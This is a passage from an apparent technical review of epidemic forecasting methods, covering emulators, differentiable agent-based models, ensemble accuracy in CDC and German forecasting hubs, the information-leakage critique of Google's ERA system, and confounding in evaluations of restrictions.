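The faster model made a full Bayesian fit practical. The fit could measure the uncertainty in the estimates but not reduce it. In a test on simulated data, the 90% range for bed-net coverage ran from 45% to 85%, because intense transmission with many nets produces data much like those from weak transmission with few.

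An *emulator* is a fast approximation that a computer learns from the slow model's own results:

1. The modeller chooses several hundred parameter sets, spread across the plausible ranges.
2. The full model runs with each set, usually several times to average out chance.
3. A statistical model or neural network learns to predict the full model's outputs from its parameters.
4. The modeller compares these predictions with runs held back from training.
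5. The emulator replaces the full model in the thousands of runs that fitting requires. The modeller then runs the full model with the chosen parameters to confirm the result.

In the illustration, 500 training runs would take three and a half days on one processor. The runs are independent, so 100 processors could finish them in 50 minutes. *Combining seasonal malaria chemoprevention with novel therapeutics for malaria prevention* used this approach, running each of 500 parameter sets ten times and holding back a tenth of the data for testing. Its emulator was a *Gaussian process*, which estimates the output for an untried parameter set from the results of similar sets, and gives a wider range when few similar sets have been run.

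Neural networks can require far more simulation runs. Mondal, Anirudh and Selvaraj (2025) used 160,000 simulations to emulate EMOD, a detailed malaria model, in *Multitask deep learning for the emulation and calibration*. Using 40–50% of them would have given similar accuracy. Tuning took about eight hours on one graphics processor. On outputs scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.006 to 0.008, a typical error of 0.08 to 0.09. The emulator ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation, but Mondal and colleagues warn that it may smooth over details and bias the fitted parameters.

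An emulator isn't always worth building. For simple compartmental models, *Integrating Machine Learning with Hybrid and Surrogate Models to Accelerate Multiscale Modeling* cites a gain of only about tenfold. Other health models are so slow that even the runs needed to train an emulator would take too long, according to *Leveraging deep generative modelling at the agent level in discrete-event simulations* (2026).

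### Emulators in malaria policy

National malaria programmes have to choose between types of bed net and insecticide spraying on a limited budget. MESA's *MINT* (2022) describes an online tool that compares the options using local data. Running simulations in advance can make such a tool fast, and the dataset behind it, *MINT-data-v20230208* (2023), contains 2,540,160 of them. But programmes can't use stored results to assess a type of net that nobody simulated.

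*MINTverse* (Santoni) presents a neural-network emulator of Imperial College London's malaria model. Eight repeats of one scenario took 23.6 minutes with the full model and 22 milliseconds with the emulator on an ordinary processor, about 64,000 times faster. For 10,000 simulations, the full model took 48.3 days and the emulator 3.38 minutes. Santoni writes that governments use these systems but doesn't name a malaria programme that has based a decision on the emulator. An older example has a clearer link to planning. *Malaria intervention scale-up in Africa* (Korenromp, Mahiané and colleagues, 2016) summarised simulations from another detailed model, OpenMalaria, with simple statistical formulas for the malaria module of Spectrum, a health-planning program.

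Santoni's emulator accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the full model's outputs. The remaining 0.2% corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5% of the outputs' standard deviation. If malaria prevalence varied across the scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the emulator would typically be off by 0.9 points. That is accurate enough to tell a good plan from a bad one, but perhaps not to choose between two similar nets. The 99.8% also measures agreement only with the full model, so even an emulator that matched that model perfectly could make wrong predictions about malaria.

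Shackleton and colleagues object that emulators are black boxes and may need retraining when a modeller adds an intervention. This opacity matters less than in an ordinary black-box forecast, because a programme can use the emulator to find promising options and then run the full model on those. For COVID-19 in St. Louis, *Start from the end* used emulators to search for all the combinations of measures that would keep infections below 500,000, whereas a conventional search would have returned a single best policy.

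### Amortised inference

An emulator makes each run faster, but fitting still has to start again whenever new data arrive. *Amortised inference* moves the work to the beginning:

1. The modeller draws parameter sets from the prior and simulates an epidemic with each.
2. A neural network learns to work backwards from the simulated case counts to the range of parameters that could have produced them.
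3. The modeller enters the real counts, and the network returns an approximate posterior almost immediately.

Simulating 10,000 training epidemics at ten minutes each would still take 69 days of processor time. But the simulations can run in parallel, and the agency needs to run them only once rather than for every state and every week. The network that estimated New York City's R0 from early case counts saved work in a similar way.

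The modeller has to retrain the network after changing the equations. It can also return a confident answer for an epidemic unlike any of the simulated ones. *Neural network based surrogates for scalable Bayesian inference on a complex malaria model* lists such networks among several promising methods that modellers had not yet adopted for their slowest and most realistic disease models.

### Differentiable agent-based models

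Another remedy is to keep the agent-based model but change how the computer fits it. If a model has 27 unknown parameters, a modeller could find out which way to adjust each one by running the model once unchanged and once more for each parameter, with that parameter slightly changed. A single step of fitting then takes 28 runs. A neural network avoids this because software can work backwards through its calculations and find the effect of every parameter at once, typically with about as much computation as a few runs.

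Ordinary agent-based models don't allow this because they contain abrupt rules. If an agent stays at home whenever more than 5% of people are infected, moving the threshold to 5.1% usually has no effect on the results but occasionally changes them dramatically. A *differentiable* model replaces the jump with a smooth curve. The agent might have a 5% chance of staying at home when 2% of people are infected, 50% at the threshold and 95% when 8% are infected. The software also stores all the agents in large arrays, so a graphics processor can update them together.

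*Differentiable Agent-based Epidemiology* (2022) introduced GradABM, the best-known differentiable agent-based model. *Bayesian calibration of differentiable agent-based models* (2023) reports that such models can simulate a million people in a few seconds on ordinary hardware, and that earlier work had fitted them only by finding a single best value for each parameter. *Private Agent-Based Modeling* (2024) reports that fitting with gradients can handle more parameters than older methods and needs no emulator. However, the more accurate versions of GradABM use a neural network to set the simulation's parameters from data such as people's movements, which makes part of the model opaque.

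DEpiABS, the model by Gao and colleagues, simulates agents who earn wages, pay bills and run out of supplies. They follow written rules to decide whether to stay at home, work, shop or go to hospital, and the model contains no neural network. It simulated 1,000 agents for 30 days in 1.40 seconds, 200 to 250 times faster than an unoptimised version of the same model. Gao and colleagues report a time of under 1.5 seconds for a million people, but they simulate a small population and rescale the result.

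They compared its forecasts with GradABM's for ten Massachusetts counties. *Normal deviation* is the total error divided by the total of the actual figures. Lower is better on both measures.

| | DEpiABS | Best GradABM, with extra data | GradABM without extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, normal deviation | 0.92 | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| COVID-19 deaths, mean absolute error | 12.97 | 30.02 | 73.66 |
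| Flu-like illness, normal deviation | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Flu-like illness, mean absolute error | 1.47 | 1.22 | 2.64 |

DEpiABS forecast COVID-19 deaths better and didn't need the extra data, but the results for flu-like illness were mixed. Neither model's COVID-19 score is impressive, though, because a forecast of zero deaths every week would have a normal deviation of 1.

Gao and colleagues call DEpiABS "fully interpretable", and a reader can follow every rule. The fitted values are harder to trust because the model has 27 adjustable parameters, including the average monthly bill and the chance of a mutation, and a single curve of deaths can't determine that many. Census data could supply some of them.

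The rescaling is a more serious problem for policy. The reported forecasts came from only 500 agents, and the software rescaled each simulated curve to match the average and spread of the real data. If a measure halved simulated deaths on every day, matching the new curve to the same data would turn it back into the original forecast. Even an official who had read every rule in the model could not get an estimate of the lives saved from it unless the modeller kept the scaling fixed between scenarios.

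### Labour

Faster computing doesn't shorten the work of deciding what a model should contain. Modellers can adapt a flu transmission model to another state by updating the figures for population, contacts and immunity, but adapting it to malaria would mean adding mosquitoes. Even small changes require expertise. Shackleton and colleagues warn that altering their model's structure could give misleading results, because researchers estimated many of its parameters together and the values depend on one another.

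In *Using machine learning to forecast peak health care service demand in real-time*, Morbey, Todkill and colleagues (2025) favour machine learning partly because mechanistic approaches, though they can be accurate, "require considerably more work to develop". In a pilot for England's 2022–23 winter, they forecast when demand from children under five would peak over the next 28 days and how high the peak would be. They used two data series, calls about coughs to NHS 111, the health service's telephone line, and emergency visits for bronchiolitis. For each series, their software tried 252 combinations of method and inputs, with a separate model for each of the 28 days ahead. That made 7,056 models per series, far more than anyone could build by hand.

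The software selected random forests, which average many decision trees, for both series. On 26 November, the forecast for emergency visits correctly placed the peak three days later but was about 9% too high. The forecast for cough calls indicated that the peak had already passed. Then an unusual rise in group A streptococcal infections, and the news coverage of it, worried parents. Calls climbed to 1,843 on 6 December, 39% above the previous record.

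Once the rise began, a simple linear regression correctly forecast that it would continue, while the random forest and some other high-scoring methods still indicated that the peak had passed. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't forecast a value higher than any in that data. The test used to choose the method may also have favoured the random forest, because Morbey and colleagues split past days at random into training and test sets, which favours a method that looks up similar days.

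They conclude that new series are quick to add, but that automated forecasts should always come with expert interpretation. Without it, a report meant to track RSV could have suggested that the virus was exceptionally widespread, even though the extra calls had another cause.

*Meeting Global Health Needs via Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2025) extended automated forecasting to six diseases that people can catch from animals, in eight countries. Its pipeline ran nine models on 757 combinations of disease and region, with an average of 2,326 input features. LightGBM, the boosted-tree program that Flusion also uses, took the least computing time, and its 95% ranges covered 94.4% of outcomes. The neural networks took longer to tune, and their 95% ranges covered only about 8% of outcomes. The study included no mechanistic or foundation models.

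Choosing the best model for each case more than halved the average error, but the pipeline selected models using the same test results it then reported, which exaggerates the gain. Extending a model to a new region took few resources but was unreliable. In four of six trials, a model borrowed from a similar region did at least as well as a local one, but for campylobacteriosis, a gut infection, in Kalmar, Sweden, its error was more than three times the local model's. Someone has to catch such failures, and coverage of 8%, before a forecast reaches an official.

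If a system like Google's ERA can write and score thousands of programs for each disease, an agency may not need specialists to build models by hand. *EpidemIQs* (2025) applies a similar idea to mechanistic models, with one AI agent specifying a model and another writing and running the simulation. The argument is convincing for programming, since ERA rebuilt eight COVID-19 models from short descriptions, but the specialists also decided which measurements to trust and whether a fitted value was plausible. Selecting programs by their past scores also carries the risk seen in England, where the method with the best record missed the surge.

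Checking forecasts can easily become the main cost. Spending five minutes on each of the pipeline's 757 monthly forecasts would take an analyst 63 hours a month. Agencies can automate some of this work, and Morbey and colleagues recommend a test that flags data outside the range of past observations. Such a test would have flagged the cough calls in December 2022, but someone would still have had to recognise that parents were worried about strep.

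## Which kind of model has forecast more accurately

So far, no kind of model has reliably given better forecasts than the others. If one had, an agency might accept a large computing bill, or a model that nobody can follow, in order to use it. The longest record comes from FluSight, CDC's flu forecasting hub. *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention's FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared ten seasons of the hub's forecasts and found that no type of model consistently beat the others.

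### Ten seasons of flu forecasts

Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones from 2014–15 to 2019–20, when teams forecast levels of flu-like illness. Hines and colleagues found no consistent difference between the types from 2021–22 to 2024–25, when teams forecast hospital admissions instead. Ensembles did better overall, and CDC's own ensemble was among the top forecasts every year.

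Mechanistic and machine-learning models may have caught up, but the target changed between the two periods, from flu-like illness to hospital admissions, and so did the score. For the earlier seasons, Hines and colleagues scored each team by the geometric mean of the probabilities it had given to the values that occurred. A team that gave 40% to one week's outcome and 10% to the next week's would score 20%. For the later seasons they used relative WIS, which also gives credit for being close. Flu-like illness also had a much longer record than hospital admissions, which probably suited models that extrapolate from the past.

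The lack of a difference in recent seasons is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each season has few models of each type. Hines and colleagues used a rank-sum test, which ranks the models by accuracy and calculates how often chance alone would separate two types so clearly. If a season had three mechanistic and three machine-learning models, and the mechanistic ones took the top three places, the test still wouldn't find a difference at the usual 5% threshold. Two of the 20 ways to divide six places between two groups of three put one group entirely ahead, so chance would produce a result this lopsided 10% of the time.

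When different teams build the models, a comparison of model types also reflects differences between the teams. Forecasts tended to be more accurate the longer a team had taken part in FluSight, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Experienced teams may have learned how holidays distort the reports, or teams with poor results may have dropped out. Either way, an experienced team's autoregressive model could beat a new team's neural network for reasons unrelated to the choice of model. It is fairer to compare models built by the same team. Ray and colleagues did this with Flusion's components, and whether boosted trees beat the autoregressive model depended on the training data.

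Scores from different seasons aren't directly comparable either, since some winters are harder to forecast than others. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, measured this without using any forecasting model. Their method splits a series into waves of different frequencies, much as a prism splits light. If *f*(ω) is the share of the variation at frequency ω, forecastability is

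$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{-\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} f(\omega)\log f(\omega)\,d\omega}{\log 2\pi}$$

The score runs from 0% for pure noise, which spreads its variation evenly over all frequencies, to 100% for a single repeating wave. Flu admissions in California scored 19.5% in 2021–22 and 41.6% in 2017–18, the season with the highest peak. Over two decades, the size of the peak accounted for about 81% of the differences in score between California's seasons.

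This doesn't mean anyone could have predicted the height of those peaks. White and León calculated the measure from complete seasons, and a large, smooth wave gets a high value whether or not people expected it. The two seasons on either side of the 2009 flu pandemic were less forecastable than their size would suggest. Places with larger populations were more forecastable, which fits CDC's finding for 2023–24 that relative WIS was generally lower in places like Texas and California than in Alaska and Puerto Rico. Comparing models' scores is therefore of little use unless the models forecast the same places in the same weeks.

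### COVID-19 cases and deaths

The COVID-19 hub compared mechanistic and black-box models, and the more accurate kind depended on what was being forecast. According to Ray's review of forecasts made from mid-2020 to late 2021, the most accurate model of cases for a long time was LNQ-ens1, which used machine learning. The most accurate model of deaths was UMass-MechBayes, which was mechanistic. Ray concluded that neither approach can be assumed in advance to be better for an ordinary forecast.

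A likely reason for the split is the delay between infection and death. Most people who will die in the next two or three weeks are already infected, so a model that represents the delay can forecast deaths from infections that have already happened. Next month's cases depend on infections that haven't happened yet and on how many people get tested, so a fixed set of equations helps less in forecasting them.

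Ray also showed that a model with a worse overall score can still be useful. In Missouri, during the 2021 Delta wave, a transmission model called Karlen-pypm identified the rise better than the hub's ensemble did, but its forecasts near the peak were far off. Its WIS for the whole period was worse than the ensemble's. A hospital that mainly wanted early warning of a new wave should still have preferred Karlen-pypm at the start, though it would have needed to know when to stop relying on the model.

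By 2024–25 the hub was forecasting hospital admissions, and its leading individual models came from every family of model. Aygün and colleagues list an autoregressive model, a boosted-tree model and a model based on renewal equations among the best.

The flu results for the same winter depended on the measure. In *season summary 2025*, a review by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi forecasting group, PSI-PROF had the lowest average WIS, at 128.6 compared with the ensemble's 140.8. But CEPH-Rtrend, whose COVID-19 version is the renewal model on Aygün and colleagues' list, had the lowest absolute error, a measure that depends only on the central forecast. Most models' 95% ranges were too narrow. A planner who needed a single number could reasonably have chosen a different model from one who needed a worst case.

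### How much an ensemble gains

Ensembles have the best long-run record, but their advantage over the best single model is often tiny. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* gives figures for 28 models that forecast COVID-19 deaths between April 2020 and November 2021. On average, the ensemble's error was 66% of the error from carrying the last value forward, compared with 67% for the best single model and 87% for the median model.

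Correlated errors explain most of this. If *N* unbiased models are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

The same paper found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of COVID-19 case models. With 28 models, the formula gives 0.78, and 0.78 × 87% is 68%, close to the ensemble's actual 66%. The match is rough, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the errors from forecasts of deaths. With no correlation at all, the figure would have been about 16%. (*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* puts the ideal case for 28 weaker models at 3%, but it divides the error by 28. Averaging divides the variance by 28 and the error only by the square root of 28, which gives 18%.)

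Nobody knew in April 2020 which model would turn out best, so comparing 66% with 67% is the wrong comparison for an agency. An agency had to choose between the ensemble and a model picked in advance. Using the ensemble protects it against a bad pick, and even a typical pick would have had an error of 87%.

This protection has held up in flu seasons, though the ensemble has rarely ranked first. CDC's flu ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth out of 17 in 2022–23. In 2023–24, CDC scored 28 contributed models. Only Flusion beat the ensemble, while nine did worse than a baseline that repeats the last observed value. The ensemble's relative weighted interval score (WIS) also varied least across locations, and it beat the baseline in every one.

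Germany's experience was similar. In 2024–25, eight models forecast visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that most models beat simple benchmarks. The combined forecast was among the best but, unlike in earlier German projects, didn't consistently beat the individual models. With eight models, errors have less room to cancel than with the dozens in a US hub, but the correlation between the models' errors probably matters more. In the formula, going from eight models to 28 at a correlation of 0.6 lowers the error by only about 3%.

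### The 2025–26 flu season

The most recent full evaluation is CDC's report on 2025–26. Thirty-four teams submitted forecasts from 53 models, and CDC scored the 39 that submitted at least 75% of the possible forecasts. CDC's ensemble ranked seventh and was one of 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction.

The 75% rule may have affected the comparison between model types. CDC lists ten models that contributed to the ensemble but submitted too few forecasts to be scored. At least two of them were transmission models, judging by their names, which contain "SIRS" and "Pyrenew".

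The ensemble's forecasts were worst when hospitals most needed them. Admissions started to rise in mid-November and peaked in the week ending 27 December. CDC first published the forecasts on its website on 12 December, about two weeks before the peak. Both the 50% and the 95% range then missed the late-December increase and the mid-January decrease. A hospital that had staffed for the top of the 95% range would still have been short of nurses in late December if its admissions followed the national curve.

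Models have missed turning points more than once. In 2023–24, the ensemble's 50% range missed the November rise and the January decline, and coverage across the models was lowest at the peak on 30 December. In Germany, many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned too early. They predicted that severe infections would turn in late January, but the turn came in mid-February.

A median ensemble is prone to missing turning points because its members disagree about when they will come. Suppose hospitals admitted 30,000 patients last week. One model forecasts 45,000 weekly admissions in two weeks, another 31,000, and a third 22,000 because it estimates that the peak has passed. The median is 31,000, close to the baseline forecast of no change. The ensemble also takes the median of the members' outer quantiles, so its range can be too narrow to include either a surge or a collapse.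 Combining forecasts can't help much if none of the models has information about the turn.

Google's entry, an ensemble of programs written by AI, came first in the CDC's ranking (Shamsi, 2026, *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*). It combined several methods, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the families. The leaders in other hub comparisons are just as mixed.

| Forecasts | Leading entry | Type |
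|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, much of 2020–21 | LNQ-ens1 | Machine learning |
| COVID-19 deaths, much of 2020–21 | UMass-MechBayes | Mechanistic |
| Flu admissions, 2023–24 | Flusion | Ensemble of boosted trees and an autoregressive model |
| Flu admissions, 2024–25, by absolute error | CEPH-Rtrend | Mechanistic (renewal equation) |
| Flu admissions, 2025–26 | Google | Ensemble of AI-written programs |

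For forecasts of respiratory diseases a few weeks ahead, officials can infer very little about a model's accuracy from its type alone. The model's own track record is a better guide, provided that it comes from forecasts made in real time.

### ERA and the revised data

Google's first claim to have beaten CDC's hubs came from a largely retrospective test. Aygün and colleagues, whose paper later appeared in *Nature*, tested ERA on COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season after most of that season was over. ERA's average weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better, was 25.9, 11% below the CDC ensemble's 29.1. ERA also scored better in most states. When it rebuilt eight of the hub's models from their public descriptions, six of the new versions beat the originals.

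The hub's teams made each week's forecast from what hospitals had reported by then. ERA used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, which included late reports and corrections. Suppose a state first reports 100 admissions for a week, later revises this to 130, and has 140 the following week. A team that expects a rise of five would forecast 105 at the time and miss by 35. In May, the same method would start from 130, forecast 135 and miss by five. The second forecast is better only because of *information leakage*, where a test gives a model information that nobody had when the real forecast was due.

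Aygün and colleagues had acknowledged ignoring possible differences in the data available on each date, but they said ERA's lead reflected superior accuracy and was not a statistical artefact. Bracher and Funk obtained the forecasts from Aygün's team and sorted the results by how much the latest count available to the hub's teams was later revised. Values in this table are relative to the CDC ensemble, so 1 means a tie with it.

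| Later revision of the latest count | Share of forecasts | ERA's relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA had no advantage where the count barely changed. Sorting by the number of admissions added or removed gave the same result, with a relative WIS of 1.01 for changes of at most one admission. ERA's lead was also concentrated in a few places and dates. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week, where the ensemble's average WIS was 189 and ERA's was 88, accounted for 20% of the total lead. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024, when holiday reporting was least reliable, accounted for 28% of the total lead.

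Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire gain. The table supports their main point, but the middle rows fit it less well, because ERA led by 8% where revisions were between 1% and 5% and by only 5% where they were between 5% and 10%. Small revisions may have helped more than their size suggests, or ERA may have had a slight advantage of its own. Rerunning ERA on the data as they stood each week would show which. ERA's wins over the original hub models need the same check, because the original forecasts were also made from real-time data.

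Tying with a national ensemble is still a considerable achievement for an automatic system, and Bracher and Funk call it impressive. They object to how the system was tested, and the same objection applies to many other tests. They write that retrospective studies based on hub archives regularly fail to reconstruct the data that teams had at the time, even though archives of old data exist for this purpose. When a new model is reported to beat archived hub forecasts, as Mantis's developers reported for COVID-19 deaths, the result is hard to judge without knowing which version of the data the model used.

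Tests on final data also leave out nowcasting, the step in which real forecasters estimate what recent figures will be after revision. Teams in the German hub needed this step because every series was subject to later revision. Schienle describes the nowcasts as convincing overall, but the Christmas break made some of them too high in early January. A model with excellent equations that did well in a retrospective study would still do badly in use if its nowcasts were poor.

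The Google team had already run a better test by the time Bracher and Funk published their critique in August 2026. Throughout the 2025–26 season, Martinson and colleagues submitted forecasts from a revised system before anyone knew the outcomes, so no later data could leak in. Bracher and Funk confirm that this version topped the leaderboards for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, the three diseases in the test. Three first places among dozens of entries are hard to attribute to luck. The RSV result is especially interesting because the programs had so little past data to learn from.

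The real-time success doesn't show that the 11% claimed for the previous season was right, because the Google team had changed its method and a model's relative performance can change a lot from year to year. But it shows that AI-written forecasting programs can outperform all competing models when they use the same data. An agency now has good reason to include these programs' forecasts among those it uses, even if it doubts the earlier paper.

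### Testing models on simulated outbreaks

Outbreaks in neighbouring states are too alike to provide much independent evidence. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) tried to avoid this problem by simulating outbreaks that differed as much as possible. They used the agent-based model Covasim with a population of one million and Sweden's age structure.

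They varied four properties of the disease: how long symptoms last before they become severe, how long people without symptoms take to recover, the share of infected people who develop symptoms, and the share of those who become severely ill. Each property had three possible values, which made 81 diseases. Each disease spread under four patterns of behaviour, for a total of 324 outbreaks. One pattern followed real mobility data from western Sweden during the pandemic, one rose and fell with the seasons, one changed abruptly as if in a lockdown, and one stayed constant.

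Fourteen models forecast the number of people in hospital one and two weeks ahead. Each was the most accurate at some point and the least accurate at another, and their accuracy depended on how fast the disease was spreading. Mechanistic models did better relative to statistical ones at 14 days than at 7. This makes sense because hospital numbers that are rising today will probably be higher next week whatever the cause, but over a longer period the falling number of susceptible people matters more.

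The design favoured the mechanistic models somewhat. The outbreaks were simulated with a transmission model, and the basic mechanistic forecaster started with the correct population size and assumed that almost everyone was susceptible, which was true in the simulation. In a real flu season, modellers don't know the level of immunity or the true current number of patients. The comparison also included no complex black-box models, such as boosted trees or neural networks. Its non-mechanistic entries were fairly simple curves and regressions.

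Béchade and colleagues also tested six ensembles. The best on simulated data was a new *adaptive* ensemble, which takes account of how fast the disease is currently spreading when it combines the models, but it was only slightly better than a plain median. On real COVID-19 data, the individual models did worse, much as Rama and colleagues' two systems did in London, and the median ensemble came first. The adaptive ensemble had probably learned from the simulations which models to favour at each stage of an outbreak, and real outbreaks didn't follow the same pattern. An agency therefore loses little accuracy by using the median.

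They also found that the ensemble's error tended to be larger when the individual forecasts disagreed more. They measured disagreement with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Forecasts of 90, 100 and 110 have a coefficient of 0.1, and forecasts of 50, 100 and 150 have a coefficient of 0.5, although both sets have the same median. An agency could publish this figure beside the ensemble as a warning. A low figure is weaker evidence of a small error than a high figure is of a large one, because models that share the same data can all be wrong together.

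### Dengue in Freetown

Most of the evidence so far concerns respiratory diseases in rich countries. Sesay, Ngunyi and Imboga (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals*, compared four kinds of model on dengue in Freetown, Sierra Leone. They used ten years of monthly case counts, trained each model only on data from before the forecast, and scored 32 forecasts at each of three horizons (one, two and three months).

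The winner at all three horizons was a statistical model called INGARCH. It calculates the expected count for a month, μ<sub>t</sub>, from the season, the previous month's count *Y*<sub>t−1</sub> and the previous month's expected count:

$$\log\mu_t = b_0 + b_1\sin\frac{2\pi m_t}{12} + b_2\cos\frac{2\pi m_t}{12} + b_3\log(1+Y_{t-1}) + b_4\log(1+\mu_{t-1})$$

where *m*<sub>t</sub> is the number of the calendar month. The mechanistic model was a renewal equation:

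$$\mu_t = R_t\,(0.6\,Y_{t-1} + 0.3\,Y_{t-2} + 0.1\,Y_{t-3})$$

with a reproduction number that followed the same seasonal pattern every year.

The two formulas look alike but respond differently to an unusual month. If the last three counts all double, the renewal forecast doubles too. In INGARCH, with *b*<sub>3</sub> at 0.5, a doubling of last month's count raises next month's forecast by about 41%. This smaller response helps when a jump in reports is partly chance, which could be why INGARCH scored better. The renewal model's ranges contained about the right share of outcomes, but Sesay and colleagues found that this was largely because the ranges were very wide. The model's reproduction number couldn't differ between a good year and a bad one, so the fit probably treated those differences as noise.

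The neural network was competitive, and its ranges were on the wide side. Its 90% range three months ahead contained all 32 outcomes, when a well-calibrated range would have contained about 29. A simpler regression gave the narrowest ranges, and outcomes fell outside them far too often. Adding the previous month's rainfall, temperature and humidity improved the regression's forecasts slightly, possibly by chance, and didn't improve the renewal model's forecasts at all.

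Thirty-two overlapping forecasts for a single city are not enough to rank four methods. The comparison is also a weak test of mechanistic modelling, because the renewal model left out mosquitoes and had no data on who was already immune. Yu and colleagues' model of chikungunya and Zika did include mosquitoes, and it was about as accurate as simple statistical methods. For a health department in Freetown, INGARCH is attractive in practice because it has few parameters and did best on ten years of monthly counts.

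### Longer horizons and new diseases

Hospitals order vaccines and plan winter wards months ahead, well beyond the few weeks that the hubs score. Béchade and colleagues note that accuracy generally falls quickly beyond a month. Weekly hub scores can't show whether the slight gain that mechanistic models made between 7 and 14 days might continue over a whole season, or whether errors in their parameters might build up and cancel it.

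CDC publishes an outlook for each respiratory disease season. It released the 2025–26 outlook in August 2025 and updated it twice. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the overall peak for respiratory diseases was within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected. Errors for one disease can offset errors for another in a combined total. A hospital can use the total to plan beds, but it needs the separate figures to decide how many children's beds to keep for RSV. With one outlook a year, it will take a long time to tell whether accurate outlooks reflect skill or luck.

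The hubs don't score answers to what-if questions either. Ray thinks mechanistic models have the advantage in these scenario projections because modellers can build in expert knowledge that a model trained on past data might never learn. His reasoning is sound, but it is based on what the models contain, and no leaderboard results support it.

Nearly all the scores come from diseases that agencies had already been tracking for some time. RSV in 2025–26 comes closest to an exception, but doctors already knew the virus well and expected it every winter. Ray advises officials to use only models with a record of reliable performance, or at least to be careful with models that have a short record. He quotes Carrie Reed of CDC's influenza division, who said that "a bad prediction can be worse than no prediction at all". In the first weeks of a new epidemic, officials have to make decisions before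 any model has a record on the disease.

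## Forecasting under changed conditions and choosing for the decision at hand

A model's past accuracy is a good guide to its next forecast only while conditions stay similar, and sometimes a health department tries to change them. Closing schools because a model forecasts a surge in flu may prevent the surge, whereas if a hospital opens a ward because of the same forecast, about as many people will catch flu as if it hadn't.

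### Decisions that alter transmission and decisions that respond to it

A health department choosing among school closures, mask requirements and vaccination campaigns needs a projection for each option, because these measures change how many people become infected. Opening beds, hiring nurses and postponing operations change how well hospitals cope with those people, so a hospital planning these steps needs a forecast of arrivals.

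*Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) illustrates the difference with two simulated curves of hospital admissions. One follows the epidemic as it happened. The other assumes earlier vaccine eligibility and stricter mask rules, and its peak is lower and later. Even a perfect forecast of actual admissions couldn't have produced the second curve. But that curve depends on what the modellers assumed about vaccines and masks. They also assumed a fixed ratio of infections to admissions, though earlier vaccination would probably have changed that ratio by making infections milder.

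### Why restrictions can look harmful in past data

Governments usually impose restrictions when an epidemic is getting worse. Suppose a dataset covers 100 weeks, and half are bad weeks, when a new variant or cold weather drives admissions up. Restrictions always lower the weekly change in admissions by 20 percentage points, and the government imposes them in most of the bad weeks but few of the others.

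| | Number of weeks | Average weekly change in admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad weeks with restrictions | 40 | +20% |
| Bad weeks without restrictions | 10 | +40% |
| Quiet weeks with restrictions | 5 | −30% |
| Quiet weeks without restrictions | 45 | −10% |
| **All weeks with restrictions** | **45** | **+14%** |
| **All weeks without restrictions** | **55** | **−1%** |

A black-box model trained only on restrictions and admissions would learn that admissions grow 15 points faster under restrictions. Its forecasts could be quite good as long as officials keep imposing restrictions in the same circumstances, because restrictions would still be a sign that admissions are about to rise. But an official who used the model to decide whether to lift restrictions would expect lifting them to slow growth by 15 points, when it would actually speed growth up by 20.

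Statisticians call this *confounding*. In the example, adding a variable that separates bad weeks from quiet ones would solve the problem, because restrictions lower growth by 20 points within each group. But real data rarely include everything officials knew when they acted, such as a hospital's warning by phone that it was running out of beds.

Recent case counts are also hard to account for, because they both influence the next restriction and result from the last one. Suppose restrictions in week 1 reduce cases in week 2, and officials respond by relaxing the rules in week 3. Comparing only places with equal counts in week 2 removes much of the first restrictions' benefit from the estimate, but ignoring those counts means comparing places where officials saw a crisis with places where they didn't. *Time-varying confounding in epidemic intervention evaluations* (2025) points out that statisticians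 have methods for this, but that infectious-disease researchers have relied almost entirely on transmission models.

Some researchers have used pattern-learning models for what-if questions anyway. *Forecasting and what-if analysis of new positive COVID-19 cases* describes time-series models trained on cases, mobility and restrictions during Italy's first three waves. The models' results under different restrictions seemed to favour targeted regional measures over a total lockdown or reopening. That may be right, but Italy's government tightened its rules when cases were climbing, and this timing alone could have produced a similar result.

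In a mechanistic model, lower contact rates can't cause more infections, which rules out the worst mistake. But modellers still have to estimate the size of the effect. If they use the bend in the case curve after schools closed, their estimate will also include the effect of any caution that parents adopted in the same week. *Time-varying confounding in epidemic intervention evaluations* notes that researchers often treat transmission models as causal because of their structure. That structure helps most when the estimate comes from a separate source, such as a randomised trial or surveys of how many people children met before and after a closure.

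Even a sound estimate of an intervention's past effect may not apply the next time it is used, as *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) warns. Statisticians call this the problem of *transportability*. When schools closed in spring 2020, many parents were already at home. If schools closed in 2026, children might spend the day with friends or grandparents, so the closure could prevent fewer infections or shift them to older people.

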